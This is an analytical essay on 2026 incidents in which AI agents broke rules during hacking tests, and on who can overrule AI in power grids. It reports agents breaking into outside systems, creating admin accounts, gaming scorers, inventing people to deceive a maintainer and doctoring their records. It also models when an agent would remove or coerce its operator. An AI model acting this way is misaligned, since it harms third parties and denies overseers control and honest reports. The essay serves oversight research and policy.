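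Even when people did interfere, the agents' response was a poor test of whether they would accept being overruled. Hugging Face cut off the remaining agents on 13 July. In METR's examples, the agents noticed that their credentials had failed, reported this to the board, or waited for the service to recover. One wondered about getting a new credential. Some apparently thought the lockout was a technical fault, so they may not have been deferring to people when they waited.

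The agent that started the new message board, days after OpenAI had wiped the first one, was looking for help with an impossible task. It did not know that other agents had opened another board five hours earlier. OpenAI notes that the research model had been in training while the original board existed. The model may have learned then that it could reach other agents this way. So although the board's return looks more like defiance, the agent may not have intended to undo what the security team had done.

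The agents came closest to removing the people who could overrule them in the week after the attack, when they gained administrator control of some of OpenAI's own computers. An administrator can lock other people out. OpenAI's staff deleted 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created, and their description of that week doesn't mention any attempt by the agents to stop them. METR did not examine this period, so the only evidence about the most worrying part of the episode comes from OpenAI.

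### Cheating or going rogue

Many headlines said the agent had gone rogue. Alan Woodward, a visiting professor of cybersecurity at the University of Surrey, disagreed, telling Stokel-Walker that the agent had cheated to do what OpenAI asked. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, thought "rogue" was fair if it meant behaviour far outside what OpenAI intended, rather than malicious goals of the model's own. In his view, an agent clearly should not break into an outside firm's systems to finish a test.

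Neither Hobbhahn nor Woodward thinks the agents had turned against people. They disagree about whether an agent that is still working on its assigned task is doing as it was told. The findings published a month later support Hobbhahn, because the instructions allowed each agent to use only one flaw in one piece of software, and the agents' own reasoning shows that they understood this. An agent can break its instructions while still working on its task, just as a salesman can burgle a competitor to meet his sales target. Woodward was right about the cheating, but it went further than he could have known in July, because the agents were trying to cheat a check that did not exist.

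In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell defends a reading like Woodward's. She sees the summer's incidents as reward hacking, or scoring well on a task in a way its designers did not intend. "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks," she says. She worries that talk of rogue machines hides the human decisions that made the incidents possible.

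OpenAI found support for this explanation in its training records. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a program that it could test but not see. It got hold of the original and handed in a copy, which earned it a reward. Another agent had to give a post on a practice website a particular time, but the site had no setting for this. It took control of the machine, changed the time and was also rewarded. Each reward makes similar behaviour more likely. When OpenAI reviewed one of the training runs behind the research model, it found that agents had probed their surroundings more as the run went on, and that serious cases of unauthorised communication had also increased.

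The agents' persistence made this worse. They rarely gave up on an ExploitGym task, and the longer they were allowed to reason, the more likely they were to join the message board. The test gave them no acceptable way to report that a task was broken. Controlled experiments had already found that models break more rules when the permitted way to do a task is blocked.

Reward hacking could be a rival to the instrumental explanation, if training simply taught the agents to poke around whenever they were stuck, or part of it, if they broke into Hugging Face because they expected that to help them pass. The best way to tell would be to rerun the situation with nothing useful to find at Hugging Face and let the agents know it, much as *Instrumental Choices* compares useful and useless shortcuts. Neither OpenAI nor METR reports such an experiment, so any answer has to rely on the transcripts.

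Some of the agents' behaviour was plainly calculated. One agent had planned a trick that would reveal more about the scorer, but dropped it shortly before submitting. It put the risk to its task at perhaps more than 20 per cent and thought the trick would help in fewer than 5 per cent of cases. Other behaviour looks more like habit. Many agents joined the attack with only a vague hope of finding something. They also went to great lengths to make the record of their actions look innocent, but wrote their plans openly in their reasoning, which a careful deceiver would also have worried about because a scorer with the full record could have read it. METR suggests that training may explain this difference, because OpenAI tries not to reward or penalise what models write in their reasoning.

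Both explanations therefore seem necessary. Rewards in training made the agents willing to seek a passing score in places where they weren't supposed to look, and their planning led them from there to Hugging Face. Neither explanation requires that the agents wanted to survive or had a hidden aim.

A later result is evidence against the claim that a goal alone is enough to produce such behaviour. OpenAI built a new test of how readily a model compromises outside systems during ExploitGym. The rate of compromise could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and software that OpenAI uses in its products. The task was the same, but the limits around it carried more weight. OpenAI calls these experiments preliminary, and a model that behaves well under one set of instructions may still behave badly under another. OpenAI has since begun rewarding models for stopping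 safely or saying that a task is broken.

### Other tests that reached real people

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models had attacked real organisations in six of those runs. The models' instructions said that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a setup mistake had left them connected, so they did not have to break out.

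The three models in these runs reacted differently to signs that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company and carried on. Claude Mythos 5 reasoned early on that its plan would be "NOT okay" on the real internet, then persuaded itself that the internet was simulated. It published harmful software that ran on 15 real systems. An unreleased research model concluded that its target was real and stopped.

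Anthropic at first described these cases as closer to an operational failure than to misalignment. A month later, its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* added two faults in the models, motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions. noze's *Anthropic corrects the diagnosis on its cyber incidents* reports that by September the company was using the terms "biased reasoning", in which a model reads the evidence selectively to justify what it is doing, and "recklessness". Anthropic found that Mythos 5 did unusually badly on tests of both. These faults weaken any safeguard that relies on an agent's concern for people. For instance, the grid agent's penalty for violating the operator's authority would have no effect if the agent convinced itself that the operator was part of an exercise.

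On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported a case in which an agent tried to manipulate a person whose approval it needed. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a hacking challenge for which AISI had deliberately allowed internet access. In ten of the runs, agents took 19 actions outside the scope of the test, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to put malicious code into a real open-source project, where a maintainer has to approve each change. The agent researched the maintainers, invented several people and used them to press one of the maintainers to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered coming back under a new name.

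Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone. In some runs, a faulty prompt made the challenge look impossible to solve legitimately, but agents also overstepped in runs where they had everything they needed. AISI is not certain when the agent understood it was dealing with real people.

Ciaran Martin, the first head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that people had wrongly lumped these incidents together. OpenAI's agents found a way out, Anthropic's models and a Meta model that attacked another company were connected by accident, and AISI's had permission to go online. He said that nobody was monitoring the models properly in any of these cases. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) noted in July that the OpenAI and Anthropic models seemed to be trying to complete their tests rather than pursue goals of their own.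 That also fits AISI's case. The OpenAI agents that left their own tasks to work for the others are a partial exception.

The maintainer in AISI's case had authority over the project's code but not over the agent, so deceiving the maintainer would not have freed the agent from its overseers. But the agent still needed the maintainer's approval, like the drone whose weapon stays locked without one. It tried to get that approval by fraud, and the maintainer refused. AISI warns that in several of its cases the agent was only narrowly stopped, and more by an alert person than by any technical barrier.

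## Who can overrule AI in real power grids and other infrastructure

The agents in the July 2026 break-in took over computers. An agent running a power grid would also control machinery that hospitals and water pumps depend on, and it would work alongside people and devices that can stop it. Most of those devices predate AI agents, and some are harder to bypass than a person.

### How people and machines control a grid

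Generators have to feed as much power into a grid as customers draw from it at every moment. If supply falls short, the generators slow down and the grid's frequency drops below its normal 50 or 60 cycles per second. If the frequency drops far enough, equipment disconnects to prevent damage and a whole region can black out.

Operational technology means the computers and networks that monitor and control physical equipment such as turbines, valves and circuit breakers. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight partner agencies describe the usual layers of this technology in *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025). Sensors and actuators form the bottom layer. Local controllers above them regulate single machines or processes. The next layer is supervisory software, known as SCADA, which shows operators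 the readings and sends their commands. Systems that oversee a whole site come next, and ordinary office networks are at the top.

In a grid's control room, software adjusts the output of some generators every few seconds. Human dispatchers decide which power stations to start, approve work on lines, and telephone power stations and repair crews when something goes wrong. They usually need minutes to respond, which is too slow for a short circuit, so automatic protection handles those. A device called a relay measures the current on its line and opens a circuit breaker when it detects a fault, typically in about a tenth of a second and without waiting for the control room. Other relays cut off some customers if the frequency falls too far.

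Even without AI, no single party has final control over a power grid. A dispatcher can override the software's schedule, a relay can undo the dispatcher's action, and a substation crew can lock a breaker open by hand. A relay has no judgement, but an AI agent can't mislead it with an email or have it dismissed, as it might with a dispatcher. The agent would have to change the relay's settings or falsify its measurements, and it can't do either without a connection to the relay.

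### Advice, simulation and direct control

According to CISA, predictive machine learning is typically used in the layers from the sensors up to site-wide supervision, while language models typically work in the office networks, possibly on data exported from those layers. Some modern controllers run small, pre-trained models that spot anomalies, balance loads or keep equipment in a safe state. These models act on machinery, but they cannot represent an operator or make plans about one, so the argument that an AI might find it useful to remove its operators does not apply to them.

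Language-model agents for grids are mostly advisers or research projects. *GridMind*, from the US government's Argonne National Laboratory, describes a system that makes recommendations to control-room operators, who decide what to do. One of its agents schedules power generation, and another combines weather forecasts with a grid model to see where a hurricane might break equipment. A language model coordinates the agents and explains their results in plain language. All the numbers come from established engineering tools, and the system checks them before showing them to the user. The researchers tested GridMind on standard grid models with several language models.

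Zhang, Saber and colleagues (2025) built *Grid-Agent* to find and fix power grid faults without human intervention, but have tested it only in simulation. These faults include voltages outside their limits, overloaded lines and parts of the network cut off from the rest. A planning agent proposes a series of actions, preferring to reroute power through switches, then to use batteries, and to cut customers' supply only as a last resort. A second agent carries out the plan on a separate copy of the simulated network. A third checks the result and reverses the changes if they made things worse. Zhang and colleagues present the system as exploratory, not ready for use. The simulation contains no dispatcher, so it cannot show how such a system would treat one.

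Google has let an AI system directly control the cooling in its data centres. In 2016 its AI company DeepMind supplied a system that recommended settings, which staff then applied. In 2018 the companies announced that the system was applying the settings itself. Every five minutes it read thousands of sensors, predicted how different actions would affect energy use, and chose those that would use the least energy within a set of safety limits. A local control system checked each action before carrying it out. The data-centre operators had the authority and the means to end AI control at any time, and conventional rules would then take over without any action by the AI.

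Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) describe AI's role much more broadly, writing in *Load-Bearing* that AI is becoming essential to managing the US energy grid. But AI could be essential for forecasting and maintenance planning without any agent having the power to open a breaker, so this doesn't show that agents like the one in the first section's example are already in use.

### Four features that change the calculation

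Suppose a utility did give an agent that power. With the example's original figures (a value of 100 for the finished work, a 0.3 chance that the operator halts it, and 5 subtracted for the effort of an attempt), the agent gains by trying to remove the operator only if the attempt has more than a 0.75 chance of success. Four features of infrastructure would change those figures. The new values below are also illustrative.

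| Feature | Figure that changes | Removal pays if its chance of success exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0.75 |
| The agent controls the supply to its own computers | Chance of a halt falls from 0.3 to 0.15 | 0.90 |
| The agent acts faster than people can respond | Effort falls from 5 to 1 | 0.71 |
| The agent runs ten sites, and the attempt removes the operator at one | Work at stake falls from 100 to 10 | 1.20, so never |
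| Society depends on the agent too much to stop it lightly | Chance of a halt falls from 0.3 to 0.05 | 1.00, so never |

The first feature takes away one way of stopping the agent, cutting the power to its computers. If the agent decides which lines carry current, people can't do this through the control system without its cooperation. The table assumes that half of all halts would have happened this way. The agent therefore has less need to remove the people who can overrule it, because it already has part of what removing them would have gained it.

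But an agent that controls its own power supply also faces a conflict that a chess robot never does. In a severe shortage, a dispatcher has to cut off some customers to save the rest of the grid, and the data centre that houses the agent may be one of the largest. An agent that needs to keep running has a reason to black out a town instead. A dispatcher who disagrees is then a threat to the agent, so the agent has more to gain from removing the dispatcher during the emergency, when people need the dispatcher most. The utility can avoid this conflict by running the agent's computers on a supply that the agent has no permission to switch.

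An AI agent's speed affects both how much it gains by removing the people who can overrule it and how easily it can remove them. An agent that makes a decision every ten seconds makes 8,640 a day. A reviewer who checked one a minute, with colleagues taking over through the night, would see 1,440 of them, or one in six. An agent that wants to take a single forbidden step doesn't need to remove the reviewer, because it will finish the step before anyone looks. If its plan takes a year, the operator has time to halt it after the first bad surprise, so the agent still has something to gain from removing the operator. Speed also makes removal easier. The table includes only the saving in effort, which makes little difference. The chance of success could rise much more, since an agent that can lock the operator out in two seconds will finish before the operator can react.

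How much speed helps depends on what happens when the human does nothing. Sharma and Pursiainen (2026), in *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, distinguish four kinds of oversight for infrastructure:

- **Out of the loop:** the system acts without routine human involvement, for instance to balance loads within milliseconds.
- **On the loop:** the system acts by itself during steady operation, and a supervisor can interrupt it.
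- **In the loop:** the system needs a person's approval before a high-consequence step, such as restoring service after an outage.
- **In command:** people set the goals and limits, as in a crisis that nobody planned for.

An agent with a supervisor on the loop continues unless the supervisor intervenes, so it can avoid being overruled by cutting the supervisor off. This doesn't work when the supervisor is in the loop, because the agent needs approval to act, like the drone that cannot fire without an authenticated "yes". Being fast also helps it little, since it must wait for that approval. However, requiring approval slows the grid's response, and no person could approve the very fastest tasks in time.

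An agent that works at many sites loses less when any one operator stops it. In the table, the operator at one of ten sites can stop only a tenth of the work, so the agent would gain at most 3 by removing that operator and lose 5. If it tried to remove all ten operators separately, with an independent 0.9 chance of success at each site, it would succeed everywhere only about 35 per cent of the time. In practice, a failed attempt would also warn the other sites. But if all ten control rooms depend on one supplier's login system, a single attack could lock out every operator, and the threshold would return to 0.75. Spreading an agent across many sites therefore protects each operator only if the sites do not share the means of overruling it.

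Dependence on an AI agent protects it mainly by making the operator reluctant to stop it. If stopping the agent would leave a city without power, the operator will tolerate a lot before doing so. Pendleton and colleagues expect AI to displace human labour gradually, leaving people fewer opportunities to intervene or reverse course. The agent then has almost no reason to remove the operator, which is reassuring about the operator's safety but not about anyone's control over the agent. Dependence also lets the agent make threats. If the utility decided to switch it off, an agent that could black out the city might threaten to do so, coercing the operator without locking anyone out.

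### What would still hold the agent back

The agent can do only what its connections and permissions allow. CISA recommends sending data out of the operational network for AI systems to use, without giving those systems lasting access to the network itself. GridMind could work under that rule, but the grid agent could not. *SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "bounded deployment" for a system with deliberately limited authority, connections and capacity to do damage. Such a system has separate permissions for each task, a way to undo its actions, and points at which a human must approve. These limits lower the chance that an AI system would succeed in removing the people who can overrule it. They are only as strong as the security that enforces them, as OpenAI found when its agents gained administrator rights that nobody had meant to give them.

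Separate protection systems limit physical damage. A relay, for example, opens the breaker on an overloaded line regardless of what the agent intended. Sharma and Pursiainen cite an international technical report that covers non-AI safety functions for equipment that AI controls. But relays don't protect the dispatchers' authority. If an agent cancelled every dispatcher's login but kept voltage and current within their limits, no relay would trip.

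People can also go back to running the grid by hand, with crews at substations and dispatchers on the telephone. CISA advises owners to make sure any process using AI can revert to conventional automation or manual control. It also warns that staff who rely heavily on AI may lose the skills they need for this. A utility that has not practised manual operation for five years may still be able to open its breakers but have few staff who remember the order for closing them again.

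Finally, the agent needs people to do physical work, such as replacing transformers, cutting back trees and repairing the cooling in its own data centre. Suppose removing the operator turned the repair crews against the agent, and it could finish only 60 per cent of its programme without them. Even if removal were certain to succeed, it would then be worth 60 − 5 = 55, less than the 70 the agent expects from leaving the operator alone. This is a strong reason not to attack people in general, but a weaker reason not to remove the dispatcher, because the agent could keep sending the crews work orders in the dispatcher's name. The need for people will also become a weaker deterrent if robots take over more of the maintenance.

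### Authority taken and authority handed over

None of the incidents or experiments described so far shows an AI system in control of infrastructure acting to remove its operators. In *Signals in the Noise* (June 2026), Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues wrote that nobody had confirmed a real incident of AI loss of control of any kind. The July break-in came to light a month later, but those agents were taking a hacking test, not running a grid or a waterworks. The grid scenario that Thapa and colleagues analyse is hypothetical. The lack of known cases offers only limited reassurance, because few agents have had the chance, operators do not publish every failure, and an agent that successfully deceived its operators would not appear in their reports.

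An incident at Amazon's cloud business comes closer than most to an infrastructure case, because many other services run on such systems. Bollinger and colleagues report that in December 2025 a coding agent assigned a routine bug fix chose to delete and rebuild the live system as the most efficient solution, which caused a 13-hour outage. Amazon blamed misconfigured access controls, not the AI. On either account, the agent did serious damage without acting against anyone who could stop it. It had the permissions it needed, and nobody intervened in time.

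Bollinger and colleagues distinguish two ways people could lose control of an AI agent. In the first, the agent escapes from where it was running and gathers resources for itself, which they think current systems cannot fully do. In the second, an institution deploys the agent legitimately and it goes beyond what anyone intended. They consider the second more urgent because it requires no new capability.

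That second route may not require the agent to take anything. Bollinger and colleagues found that as agents prove useful, operators check their work less critically, lose track of what the agents have done, and gradually hand over authority without meaning to. In the scenario from Thapa and colleagues, a grid operator's AI assistant reads a document that an attacker has altered and recommends a dangerous switching action. The assistant has no authority over the grid, but the operator is tired of alarms, short of time and sees nothing odd about the procedure, so the recommendation goes through.

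People can also hand over authority deliberately and for good reason. Google's move from recommended to automatic cooling spared staff the work of applying each recommendation, and they could still take back control. An operator's order would have no effect after a takeover, but it still works after a handover. The risk in a handover is that the operator may stop thinking of intervening, or may no longer know enough to do so confidently.

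Permissions and signed commands protect against an agent that takes authority, but they don't help when a dispatcher approves everything. Bollinger and colleagues point out that somebody has to watch how people respond to the agent to notice this kind of handover. A low refusal rate could mean that dispatchers have stopped checking recommendations or that the agent has improved. A utility could get a clearer answer by occasionally inserting recommendations it knows to be bad, in a simulator or with the command disabled. If dispatchers caught 18 out of 20 in January and seven out of 20 in June, their approval would have lost most of its value, even though their formal powers hadn't changed.

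An agent could encourage this decline, for example by sending so many alarms that staff stop reading them. It may not need to, because the operators' skills would also fade if it did excellent work. They would fade at the same rate whether it did that work to become indispensable or because that was its job, and its behavior would look the same in both cases.

### Why the United States could not quickly pull the plug

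On 28 October 2026, Colgan, Bradley and colleagues concluded in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a report from Brown University's Climate Solutions Lab, that federal and state officials in the United States could not quickly and legally cut the electricity to an AI that nobody can control. People often suggest this as the last resort. The AI in this case is a customer's software, running in a data centre that draws power from the grid, and does not run the grid itself.

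The report's scenario begins with a medium-sized firm that licenses a leading AI model, adapts it for commercial cyber operations, and runs it on rented machines in a shared data centre. Over several weeks the agent hacks into a few hundred organisations, including utilities and hospitals, and creates accounts for itself. It extracts payments disguised as consulting fees. The firm's monitoring shows nothing wrong because the agent supplies it with false logs. The developer of the original model controls neither the adapted version nor the machines it runs on.

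Colgan and colleagues describe six steps that people could try, with the most drastic last.

| Step | Who would act | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|
| Detect the problem | Developer or the firm using the AI | The AI hides its activity, or nobody watches closely enough |
| Disconnect the AI and revoke its credentials voluntarily | Developer or cloud provider | It has accounts that nobody knows about |
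| Shut down the model | Developer | Copies run on machines outside the developer's control |
| Shut down the data centre | Data-centre operator | The operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised |
| Force network companies to disconnect the site | Internet carriers, exchanges and the shared data centre's operator | One missed connection is enough, and the legal powers are unsuitable or untested |
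| Cut the site off from the grid | Utility, grid operator or government | Backup power keeps it running, or the AI uses computers abroad |

The last step could fail for several reasons. Officials might not know which building the agent was running in, because running a model takes far less computing power than training one, so many smaller sites could do it. Backup power could also keep the agent running. In two recent events, data centres lost their connection to the grid and switched to their own supply. The legal position is uncertain too. Heatmap News' *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug* (2026) explains that power grid rules have no provision for urgently disconnecting an industrial site because of what its computers are doing to people thousands of miles away. A court could eventually order the disconnection, but by then the agent might have copied itself elsewhere.

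Overruling an AI requires both the authority and the means. In this scenario, the utility can open the breaker that supplies the data centre, but it has no clear right to cut off a paying customer. The government might obtain that right, but it would need the utility, the data centre and perhaps several network companies to act. The firm has both the authority and the means, but the agent has used false logs to keep it from acting. The utility in the grid example is better placed, because it owns the control system and can withdraw the agent's permissions without asking a judge.

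Colgan and colleagues list four ways the earlier steps could fail to stop the AI: the developer is unwilling, the developer is unable, the AI has turned the developer's own credentials and monitoring against it, or people can't agree in time that control has been lost. If each had an independent one-in-five chance, all four would occur together in about one in 625 emergencies. But the chances may not be independent, because a capable system would try to cause all four failures together, and could do so by persuading, deceiving or coercing the people who would otherwise order a shutdown. The argument for removing someone who can overrule the AI therefore extends to a whole chain of decision-makers, though deception alone might be enough at several of the steps.

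Even without interference, people would struggle to agree that control has been lost. In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a 2025 study from the research organisation RAND, Somani, Friedman and colleagues found no clear thresholds for when such an incident should trigger an emergency response. They also warn that containment may fail if an AI gains control of significant resources before anyone detects the danger. Colgan and colleagues add that current policy proposals focus on who should decide to stop a system and neglect how to carry out that decision.

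The report's conclusion applies to a fairly narrow range of cases. A data-centre operator who agrees to help can shut the site down without relying on any of this law. The report acknowledges that officials might quickly disregard the legal obstacles in a catastrophe that threatened the whole country. And if the agent can move to other computers faster than people can find it and issue an order, cutting the power is unlikely to work however clear the law is. The legal gap matters when an agent is dangerous enough to justify a forced shutdown, but not so dangerous that everyone ignores procedure, and has not been able to move elsewhere. Such an emergency is plausible, and legislators could prepare for it by deciding in advance who may order the disconnection and how the backup generators would be stopped.

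### Human oversight in law and official guidance

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires human oversight of AI in some infrastructure. It classes an AI system as high-risk if it is a safety component in the management or operation of road traffic, critical digital infrastructure, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. According to Sharma and Pursiainen, this covers components whose failure could endanger health, safety or property and seriously disrupt the service. An agent that switches real power lines would probably qualify, but it is less clear whether an advisory system such as GridMind would.

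The Act does not forbid fully automatic operation, but it requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it with a button or similar procedure that leaves it in a safe state. Where appropriate, the system must have built-in limits that it cannot override. The organisation using it must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The competence requirement is the most relevant to gradual handover, because a stop button is of little use to an operator who has forgotten how to run the grid without the system.

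As passed, the Act applied these duties from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them for this category of system until 2 December 2027 at the latest. A utility planning to use such an agent needs to check which date the amended law sets, because under the later date it could operate the agent for more than a year before the duties applied.

The United States and its allies have relied on advice. On 1 May 2026, six cyber-security agencies from the United States, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom issued joint guidance on AI agents (CISA, 2026). *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026) tells organisations never to give agents broad or unrestricted access, especially to critical systems, and to use them only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Read literally, this rules out the grid agent.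 The guidance also says that agents increasingly operate across critical infrastructure and defence, so some organisations may already be using them in ways it advises against.

For organisations that use agents anyway, the agencies recommend several controls that bear directly on removal:

- A person approves any high-impact action before the agent takes it.
- Designers or operators decide which actions need approval, and the agent has no say in this.
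- The agent cannot change its own permissions or write to the logs that record its behaviour.
- Authorised commands carry a cryptographic signature.
- The agent stops and refers the matter to a person when it is uncertain.

Without the second control, the agent could get around the first by classifying a dangerous action as routine and never asking for approval. The signature lets the agent tell a genuine order from a forgery, as in the shutdown experiments.

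The agencies also give a small-scale example of instrumental reasoning. An agent told to keep a system running as much as possible might disable security updates, because installing them requires a restart. The administrators could then no longer decide when the machine restarts. CISA's December 2025 guidance is stricter about the largest risks, advising owners to limit AI's active control of operational technology without a human in the loop and stating that language models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions in those systems.

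In August 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) repeated the advice about low-risk tasks and human review after an incident that it linked to misaligned goals. Unlike the EU's Act, this guidance does not bind utilities, and following it costs money. The agencies ask organisations to put resilience, reversibility and containment of risk ahead of efficiency, while the agent in the grid example is told to supply the region as cheaply as possible. A utility that wants these safeguards as well as low costs will have to build them into the agent's permissions, because the agent's goal gives it no reason to provide them.
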